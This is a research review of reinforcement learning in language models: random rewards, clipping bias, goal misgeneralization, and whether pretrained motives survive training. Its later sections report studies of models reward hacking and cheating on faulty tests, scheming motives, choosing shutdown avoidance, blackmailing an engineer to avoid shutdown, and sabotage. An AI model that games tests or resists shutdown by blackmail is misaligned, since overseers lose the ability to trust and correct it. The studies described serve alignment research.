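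The exception is Gemma, which went from no successes to 48%. Qu's records showed that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. Training apparently built a fairly reliable skill from these rare successes. The standard evaluation had missed them, so pass@64 alone would suggest that reward had taught Gemma something entirely new.

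Neither side can easily explain this result. Reward can make a behaviour common even when it starts out far too rare for ordinary pass@k tests to find, so the starting model's measured abilities are a poor guide to what it can learn. Yet the other two models, which were equally good at the parts and had no measured successes, learned nothing. These are toy tasks, but they suggest that the limit on what reward can teach lies near the rarest success a training run is likely to sample.

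### Raising the starting chance of success

Developers can make success less rare before they apply a reward, for example by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend problems that a model usually fails on one attempt but solves within many, and selecting again as the model improves. Problems that were too hard at first can then be added to the training set.

Midtraining can supply missing skills. In the same synthetic setting, with the same total compute, a mixture of midtraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. Spending a small share of the compute on reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems near the model's existing range, while the hardest problems needed a larger share.

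*Behaviour injection* adds examples of useful habits to the fine-tuning data. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, identify two conditions for reward to work well. Rollouts must succeed at a rate that provides a useful training signal, and training on one example must improve performance on others. They add exploratory and exploitative behaviour to the examples so that the model tries alternatives and uses what it finds. On two reasoning benchmarks, this significantly increased the gains from reinforcement learning for several starting models.

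Another approach starts the model partway through a solution. In the earlier twenty-step example, a model that got each step right 10% of the time would effectively never finish alone. Given the first eighteen steps, it would finish about once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough for reward to work. As the model becomes reliable at the last steps, the developer can supply fewer of the earlier ones, until the model starts from the beginning.

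The difficulty is getting the model to keep the skill once the help is removed. Yang examined two released recipes that train with hints, QuestA and KnowRL, and found a net reach of at most 1.8 percentage points. In a separate small run, Yang gave an 8-billion-weight model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, in five different ways. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it improved on ordinary reinforcement learning when the model faced new problems unaided.

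More preparation is not always better. Qu cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after fine-tuning sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their solutions became less varied. If fine-tuning teaches one solution to each problem too thoroughly, the sixteen rollouts tend to be all right or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. The model may also stop trying other methods that would work better on harder problems. Fine-tuning on many different solutions should do less harm, and Bansal and colleagues found that using about 23 solutions per problem instead of one gave much better coverage.

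Fine-tuning also lowered their models' scores on six general tests outside mathematics, by four to eight percentage points on average, whereas reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The researchers therefore tried averaging the two kinds of update at every step. Among methods with one example solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 from every checkpoint. It also preserved the general scores, though accuracy on single attempts was lower.

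### What would settle it

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and many used tasks simple enough to describe in a sentence. Frontier systems are far larger, and in 2026 they proved theorems that no training text contained. These proofs show that a system can go beyond its texts, but not whether the decisive step came from the prior or from reward. A new proof can combine familiar ideas, and the starting model might also have found it with the same tools and number of attempts. Separating the contributions of the prior and reward would require testing the starting model under those conditions.

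A better experiment would use a model whose pretraining text is fully known and a task with few enough correct solutions to list them all, as with Qu's strings of digits. Researchers could then calculate the starting chance of success by adding up the probabilities the model gives to each solution, instead of inferring it from failures in a finite sample.

Researchers could adjust the training before reinforcement learning to produce models whose chances of succeeding at a task range from one in a hundred to one in a trillion. Some models would know every component of the task, and others would lack one. Each would get the same reward and the same number of rollouts. Half would train only on the full task, and half would start with easier versions. The researchers would record when each model first succeeded and repeat every run many times to separate luck from ability. Another set of models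 would get rewards unrelated to success, to control for changes that any training causes.

If models learned the full task only when their starting chance made an early success likely, the prior would be limiting what reward can teach, as those who argue for such a limit predict. If practice on easier versions took them from a one-in-a-trillion chance of success to reliable success, reward would have built an ability that the starting model had no practical chance of showing. The models with a missing component would then be the most informative. If they failed despite the easier practice, reward could combine skills a model already had but could not create a missing one. If they succeeded, and nothing in their pretraining text could have taught them the missing part, the claim that reward only amplifies existing abilities would be false.

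Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, since a larger model might need fewer examples of a component or combine components more easily. If the starting probability needed for learning kept falling as models grew, the results from small models would understate what reward can teach a frontier system.

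## What is learned when the reward does not decide

If a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward, the reward carries no information about which answers are right. Any lasting improvement must then come from the starting model, the prompt or the learning rule. These three factors also determine which of two solutions the model learns when both always earn the same reward. Researchers have tested both cases and disagree most about the coin toss.

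### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open maths model, separately with five different rewards. Each run used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a DeepSeek method that compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

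| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the commonest of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a commonest answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also worked, though at different speeds. A probability of zero produced no learning because every advantage was then zero.

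Most other models did not respond this way. Random and incorrect rewards had little effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, although correct rewards still helped OLMo. Even Qwen gained less on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

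Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have amplified, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote a Python program and then predicted its output, since it had no means of running the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers reasoned only in words. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose gradually to 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell again as the model got better at reasoning in words.

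The more frequent use of code could explain roughly half of the gain from random rewards. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for answers without it, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. This estimate is crude because the model may tend to use code on problems that suit it.

Experiments that directly changed the habit give better evidence. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4% without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward no longer helped when it was given only to answers without Python. However, incorrect rewards still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot have been the only useful habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that a drop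 in repetitive text also helped.

A model can also favor the less accurate of two methods. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. Those answers were correct 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for answers in words alone. Its improvement under informative rewards came almost entirely from problems where it stopped writing code.

### How clipping can favour what is already likely

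In the three-action example, action A's lead over B grew because C failed. When a coin toss decides the reward, no action fails more often than any other, so every advantage is zero on average, and the exact update is zero too. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues therefore expect training curves averaged over many runs to stay flat.

GRPO does not follow the exact update, however. Generating answers is expensive, so developers usually make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the answers. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio *r* of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The token's contribution to the objective is

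min(*r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A*)

where *A* is the answer's advantage and the clip function holds *r* between the two limits. Developers clip to stop a single batch from changing the policy too much. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. When rewards are random, a positive advantage is as likely as a negative one, and the effect depends on where *r* lies:

- Between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
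- Above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, but a negative one still pushes it down. The average push is downward.
- Below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer pushes the token down, but a positive one still pushes it up. The average push is upward.

Clipping therefore pulls most tokens back towards their old probabilities, but very likely tokens are an exception. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls it down, though it still pulls it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pulled down as soon as it passes 0.024. Chance can so raise the likely token's probability almost to 1, but it can hardly raise the rare token's. Over many updates, likely tokens should gain at the expense of rare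 ones, even though the rewards favour neither.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by removing it in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch so that *r* stayed at 1. None produced a robust gain within 650 steps, although some unclipped runs improved by chance. The June 2025 version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work, and the 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation.

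Oertell and colleagues found the same bias in a problem with no language model. They gave a learner two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the option the learner was more likely to choose at the start, and an ordinary policy gradient did not. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods without clipping kept performance flat under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another, which is hard to explain by a bias that always favours the same good habit.

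In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, which improved with no clipping bias present. It compares the typical sizes of the ordinary and clipping parts of an update, but under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and largely cancels out. If the clipping part always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the total of the ordinary part would grow only with the square root. A clipping part one seventeenth as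 large would then catch up after about 17², or 290, updates.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They measure damage as the advantage that right answers lose when a coin toss replaces the checker. If twelve of sixteen answers are right, correct rewards would give those twelve a combined advantage of 3, before any division by the standard deviation. By the researchers' formula, random rewards remove all 3 on average, and the advantage cancels in the same way for any number of right answers. The formula does predict that scores fluctuate less when most answers are right, as they observed, but it doesn't explain why scores would rise.

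### Leaked problems or unused ability

There is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining text contained much of MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text alone. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems.

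To test whether random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on problems it could not have seen. These were randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards, based on how close an answer came to the exact value, steadily improved Qwen beyond the starting model's best of sixteen attempts. Random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. The researchers conclude that leaked problems, rather than Qwen's skill at maths, caused the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

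But besides being new, these problems required largely different skills from MATH-500. One of the five-step answers is 8586.00036544592, and few habits that help with competition algebra would help a model calculate that by hand. A model could fail to gain from random rewards because it lacks the skill for a task or because it has not seen the answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need problems that are new to a model but within its ability.

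Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found such problems in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. They used pass@k to measure how well a model suited a task. Both models they tested scored well on two KOR-Bench categories, Operation and Counterfactual, and showed no sign of having memorised them, but both scored poorly on Cipher. The table gives accuracy before training and after training with each reward.

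| Model and task | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Cipher | 4.8% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Cipher | 8.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

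Random rewards helped both Llama and Qwen on Operation, where no problems had leaked, but never as much as correct rewards. On Cipher, where the starting models did badly, only correct rewards worked. Still, a model's initial ability is only a rough guide to whether random rewards will help. They raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on a set of logic puzzles that it could hardly solve at the start, and lowered it from 45.2% to 32.7% on another reasoning benchmark.

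Mao and colleagues tested correct and random rewards on OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training, using arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. Five billion tokens into midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points. Correct rewards thus became useful well before random ones, which suggests that a model needs more preparation to improve without feedback than with it.

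The large gain from random rewards was unreliable. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint produced most of it, reaching 59% to 77.5%. Over twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded ten points at only three. This variability may also be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo models.

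Qwen's starting score of 49.4% understated what the model could already do. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that replacing the default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also got a higher score by removing the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks a message as a user's question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model to the level it could already reach without the template. A model held back by an unsuitable prompt has more room to improve by chance than to get worse.

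The evidence best supports the view that random rewards help when a model has an ability it does not reliably use. Memorised problems probably inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but they cannot explain gains on newly generated arithmetic. Clipping can favour a common habit, but some runs improved without clipping. It is still unclear why random updates should move a model towards its better habits more often than away from them. Mao and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, and they accept that the model may only be learning a more reliable way to produce answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, also treats the dispute as unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

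Researchers measuring the effect of reward should run a control with random rewards and test several model families, because a gain of 20 points on one Qwen model does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

A correct reward can also fail to distinguish between two behaviours. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the video game CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the reward had been the same whether an agent learned to fetch the coin or just to go right. Agents ignored the coin less often when it had been moved in a small share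 of the training levels.

These agents started from random weights, so pretraining did not affect the choice. The network, the learning rule and the layout of the levels must have favoured going right. One likely reason is that moving right was useful throughout a level, whereas the coin mattered only near the end.

The experiment shows which cue controlled the agents' behaviour, but the claim that they wanted to reach the right-hand side is an inference. An agent that planned a route to the end of the level could behave much like one that had a reflex to move right and jump over obstacles. To tell these apart, researchers would have to build levels where an agent must move left to reach the right-hand end, or examine the network itself.

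A language model starts with far more features it could use. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether a model tends to rely on the features it can detect most easily. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above six out of ten. The word "review" after the rating was irrelevant to the task but appeared in exactly the same training prompts, so the model could earn full reward by using either feature.

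Before reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how easily the model could detect each feature. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations and calculated how many bits they would need to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits, so it counts as more *extractable*. After reinforcement learning, they tested the model on prompts that contained only one of the two features. The easier the target was to extract relative to the irrelevant feature, the more reward the model earned on these prompts.

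A simplified model shows why this could happen. Suppose the network represents the irrelevant feature twice as strongly as the target, and training adjusts one weight for each. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so the weight on the irrelevant feature grows twice as fast. A feature's influence on the output is its strength times its weight, so the irrelevant feature has four times the target's influence. When the two disagree, the network follows the irrelevant feature, even though training never rewarded it over the target. Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a feature can be extracted rather than how strongly the network represents it, but a strong feature is usually easy to extract.

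Reward can correct the bias if some training examples separate the features. The researchers added prompts in which the irrelevant feature appeared without the target. When the target was fairly easy to extract, the model earned high reward on similar prompts once these made up just 1% of the training data. The required share was 5% in the rating task and 50% in a third task, where the target depended on counting spaces. At 50%, the model in the third task seemed to write negative text whatever the prompt contained. It had apparently learned to ignore the irrelevant feature without learning to use the target.

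The study used one pair of features at a time and excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. Results were also mixed on prompts with only the target feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. Its main finding is therefore only suggestive for large models. The later OLMo comparison by Mao and colleagues is evidence that a larger model's internal state affects what it learns, but it did not measure which features the checkpoints relied on.

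When a checker is flawed, an honest solution and an exploit can both earn full reward. *Checking the Checkers* reviews work in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit such a flaw, even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. The flaw was present for both, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

### Why training on its own answers keeps a model near its start

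Among all the policies that earn full reward, some are much closer to the starting model than others. In the three-action example, where A starts at 0.10 and B at 0.05, the nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the two in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.15), or about 1.9. The divergence is 2.3 for a policy that uses only A and 3.0 for one that uses only B. If a fourth action, D, also succeeded but the starting model picked it only once in a million attempts, a policy that used only D would have a divergence of 13.8.

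Imitation can take the model straight to D, because a teacher can supply as many examples of D as the developer wants. A model that learns from its own rollouts will almost never try D and will concentrate on A long before it does. It ends at about 2.3, above the minimum but far below 13.8. This would explain why, as Lambert argues, such a model stays near its start even without a KL penalty.

*RL's Razor* (2025) uses the idea to explain why reinforcement learning often does less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning on the same task. According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post that surveys this research, the paper claims that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it moves the policy a shorter KL distance. The post's author adds in the comments that supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the researchers limited how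 far it could move the model. If so, reward protects other abilities only indirectly, by keeping the policy near its starting point. The general test scores that Bansal and colleagues reported show the same difference between the two methods.

Researchers have looked for the same closeness in the weights. According to the forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* found that reinforcement learning left about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for supervised fine-tuning. Reward therefore seems to adjust only a small part of the network.

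Part of the difference may come from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and common optimisers move a weight by roughly that much per update at most. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need more than a hundred updates in the same direction before its stored value changed. A weight that looks untouched may have moved slightly, and a training method with a higher learning rate would appear to change more of the network. A fair comparison would match the learning rates and keep the weights at higher precision.

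*The Path Not Taken* examined the direction of the weight changes. A weight matrix's principal directions are the input directions it stretches most. According to the forum post, reinforcement learning rotated the space of these directions by about 5 degrees, compared with about 50 for supervised fine-tuning. A vector turned by 5 degrees keeps 99.6% of its length along its original direction, compared with 64% for one turned by 50 degrees. Reinforcement learning seems to change the weights mostly outside the main directions that earlier training established.

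The post concludes that reinforcement learning changes how readily a model uses what it already has, while supervised fine-tuning can also reorganise its representations. This conclusion goes beyond the measurements, and the post offers it as a loose picture that may hold only for short training. Commenters pointed to ProRL's long runs and to AlphaZero, and the author conceded that self-play does not fit this picture. Most finished models have also gone through several alternating stages of imitation and reward, so it is difficult to attribute any change in them to one method.

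A model whose weights stay near their starting values may still lose its original motives, because a small change in weights can have a large effect if the network uses those weights to choose between ways of behaving. The post speculates that a single direction might account for much of a model's good behavior, in which case one narrow push could affect its conduct on many subjects.

A more basic limitation of KL distance is that it compares only the probabilities of outputs. If training replaced the aim of helping the user with the aim of passing the tests, and both led to the same programs with the same probabilities, the KL distance on the training tasks would be zero, so the bias towards nearby policies would not prevent the change. The original aim might still be more likely to survive because the network would have to build or strengthen another one to replace it, but neither the share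 of unchanged weights nor the angle of rotation shows which aim the model has.

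## Whether motives set before reinforcement learning survive it

A model can stay close to its starting policy and still come to act for different reasons, so separate evidence is needed to show that its motives survived. A motive here is whatever leads a model to choose one act over another, such as an aim to help the user or to pass the tests. Researchers cannot observe motives directly, but they can try to infer them by putting a model in situations where different motives lead to different acts, or by reading what it writes about its reasons. Either method can be misleading.

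### Two motives with one training score

Geodesic extends its earlier model by replacing the three actions with three ways of thinking. Ineffective thinking usually fails the task. Aligned thinking, which is aimed at what the developer intended, usually succeeds both in training and out of distribution. Misaligned thinking succeeds just as often in training but leads to different behavior out of distribution. The reward depends only on success in training, so the two effective ways of thinking get the same reward, and the softmax arithmetic widens the lead of whichever starts out more likely.

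Suppose, as in the earlier example, that aligned thinking starts with probability 0.10 and misaligned thinking with 0.05, and that both always succeed in training. When the success rate reaches 99%, aligned thinking has a probability of 0.95 and misaligned thinking 0.04. If we swap the starting values, the final values swap too, but the success rate follows the same curve, so a developer who saw only the training scores could not tell the two models apart. In a new situation where misaligned thinking always does harm, the first model would do harm 4% of the time and the second 95%.

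Geodesic's simulations started from three different mixtures. Their training curves looked the same, but only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned thinking behaved well out of distribution.

In the model, training changes how often each way of thinking occurs but not its content. Training a real network could also alter a motive or form a new one. The motives are also unlikely to earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a network with a scheming motive, which behaves well only as a strategy, may sometimes defect during training and lose reward. The honest motive could then become dominant even if it was rare at first, though only slowly if the difference in reward is small. The difference can also favour the wrong motive. Christiano argues that thinking about the grader will often earn slightly more reward than thinking about the task.

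### Identical questions under two labels

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which training on one kind of prompt selects behaviour on another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions. Half the answers came from a character, Alice, who answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. The other half came from Bob, who does the reverse. Every answer opens with the character's name, so the fine-tuned model first writes one of the two names, each about half the time, and then behaves as that character would.

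The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions with label A and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63% on average over five runs, but accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. The original Gemma model scored 65%, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the zero. The model had learned to answer as Alice every time, and Alice refuses questions with label B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model learned to answer as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell sharply.

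The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights. It also held, with a few exceptions among individual answers, when the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In a larger version with twenty characters and six labels, training on three labels reduced accuracy on the other three to zero.

In the Alice and Bob experiment, the reward determines which character wins, because Bob refuses every training question and earns nothing. A version with dates is closer to Geodesic's tie. Its three characters answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse anything later. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning answers, respectively. On questions dated 2025, the 2025 and 2026 characters earn the same reward. After reinforcement learning on those questions, the 2025 character produced 81% of answers, which leaves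 at most 19% for the 2026 character. The ratio between them rose from 3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data to more than 4 to 1 in the model, consistent with the prediction that an initial lead grows, although the model's ratio just before reinforcement learning may not have been exactly 3 to 1.

The rarer character survived, and further training on questions dated 2026 raised its share to 96%. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the characters answered them. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would fix each year's failures, only for them to recur on the next year's tasks.

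Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the characters into the fine-tuning data, along with the link between each character and its refusals. Their experiments show that reward on some tasks can determine behaviour on others that are never rewarded. They do not show how often ordinary text creates such links, or whether a refusal tied to a name resembles anything we would call a motive.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

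Ordinary text contains a great deal about how AI systems behave, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model saw ordinary text, and the second saw text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth saw ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The third model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the fourth model's showed them behaving well.

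The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one that would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

| Change to the training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
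| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the first set, thousands of the documents described similar situations. The second set came from a textbook that the researchers kept out of the documents. The good examples helped on the second set too, so the model had learned more than a list of answers, but the effect of the bad examples did not carry over.

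All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model that had read about badly behaved AI also chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a developer cannot predict the finished model by adding up what each stage teaches.

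Tice and colleagues provide good evidence that pretraining can have effects that persist through fine-tuning and preference tuning. However, they did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they trained each model only once.

### The same documents before heavy reinforcement learning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of these documents on a model about the size of the company's 2025 reasoning model, o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of the model after ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left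 out safety training so that it would not mask the documents' effect.

The three models finished in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with the model trained on good documents scoring highest and the one trained on bad documents lowest. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model trained on bad documents rose and then fell, so reward did not steadily close the gap.

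The order did not hold in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven chat evaluations, including one for deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic and one that tempts the model to blackmail someone. On five of the seven, the model with the good documents and the model with the bad documents scored about the same. The good documents led to better behaviour in the blackmail scenario, and the bad documents to better behaviour on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. On all seven, both models did at least as well as the one without documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the models, whichever way the AI in them behaved.

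OpenAI also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. Scores on six of the seven chat evaluations improved during reinforcement learning, although the training tasks were unrelated to safety. On subjects the documents did not cover, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents the model had been trained on.

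### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in at least six ways.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pretraining and midtraining, with some later-only versions | Midtraining only |
| Dose | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the later-only versions | About 340 million tokens |
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini |
| Reinforcement learning | None with verifiable rewards | Mathematics, code and reasoning |
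| Safety training | Included in fine-tuning and preference tuning | None |
| Evaluation | Questions with two possible actions | The same questions, chat and agent tasks |

The stage at which the documents were added is unlikely to explain the disagreement alone. Tice and colleagues also trained a version on the good documents only in an extra stage after midtraining, which used 1 billion tokens, half of them from the documents. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, this version chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on good documents throughout. That late dose was not much larger than OpenAI's, but it may have had more effect, because larger models like OpenAI's have usually been trained on far more other text.

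OpenAI's results give the strongest support to the last row. The same three models, with the same size, dose and reinforcement learning, differed on the two-choice questions but hardly differed as agents. The documents evidently affected the models, but the effect did not extend far beyond situations like those they described.

That weakens both of the obvious conclusions. Tice and colleagues' models may have learned how an AI character answers certain kinds of questions without acquiring a motive that would guide them through a long task. OpenAI's models may never have had a general motive for reinforcement learning to remove. To show that reward had erased a motive, researchers would need to find a difference in agent behaviour before reinforcement learning and then see it shrink during training. The missing safety training adds uncertainty because, as OpenAI points out, it could have strengthened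 the documents' effect or interfered with it.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a scenario where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers then prepared four versions of a small Claude model differently and applied reinforcement learning to each. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

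The reward in those runs favoured harmless behaviour, as the documents did. The survival of the documents' effect is therefore weaker evidence than survival through OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks would have been. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect such documents to stop a model from learning to hack when its training tasks encourage hacking.

Kutasov and colleagues' account of earlier failures more directly supports the view that the prior matters. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chats without tools. They think that in agent scenarios the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AI characters. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Dispositions from pretraining may thus persist mainly in situations that later training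 does not cover.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

A forum post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, describes an experiment in which training a model only on honest answers made it cheat more. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that a model might learn the wrong thing even when trained with a perfect checker.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and the tests for each solution. One test in every problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating. The model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and checked them with another model and by hand. The final set had 146 examples.

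The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers, including the reasoning, but removed the instruction to cheat. The model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they used the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them, it cheated less often than before.

The reasoning in the honest examples may explain the cheating. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered working around the faulty test before writing a correct program. GPT-4o-mini would have written such reasoning less often without the instruction, so fine-tuning made it more likely to think about passing tests, which sometimes led it to cheat.

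Results from other models fit this account. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. Such models have less to learn from the examples' reasoning about tests and more from their honest endings. In every model, training without the instruction still led to more cheating than training with the prompt unchanged.

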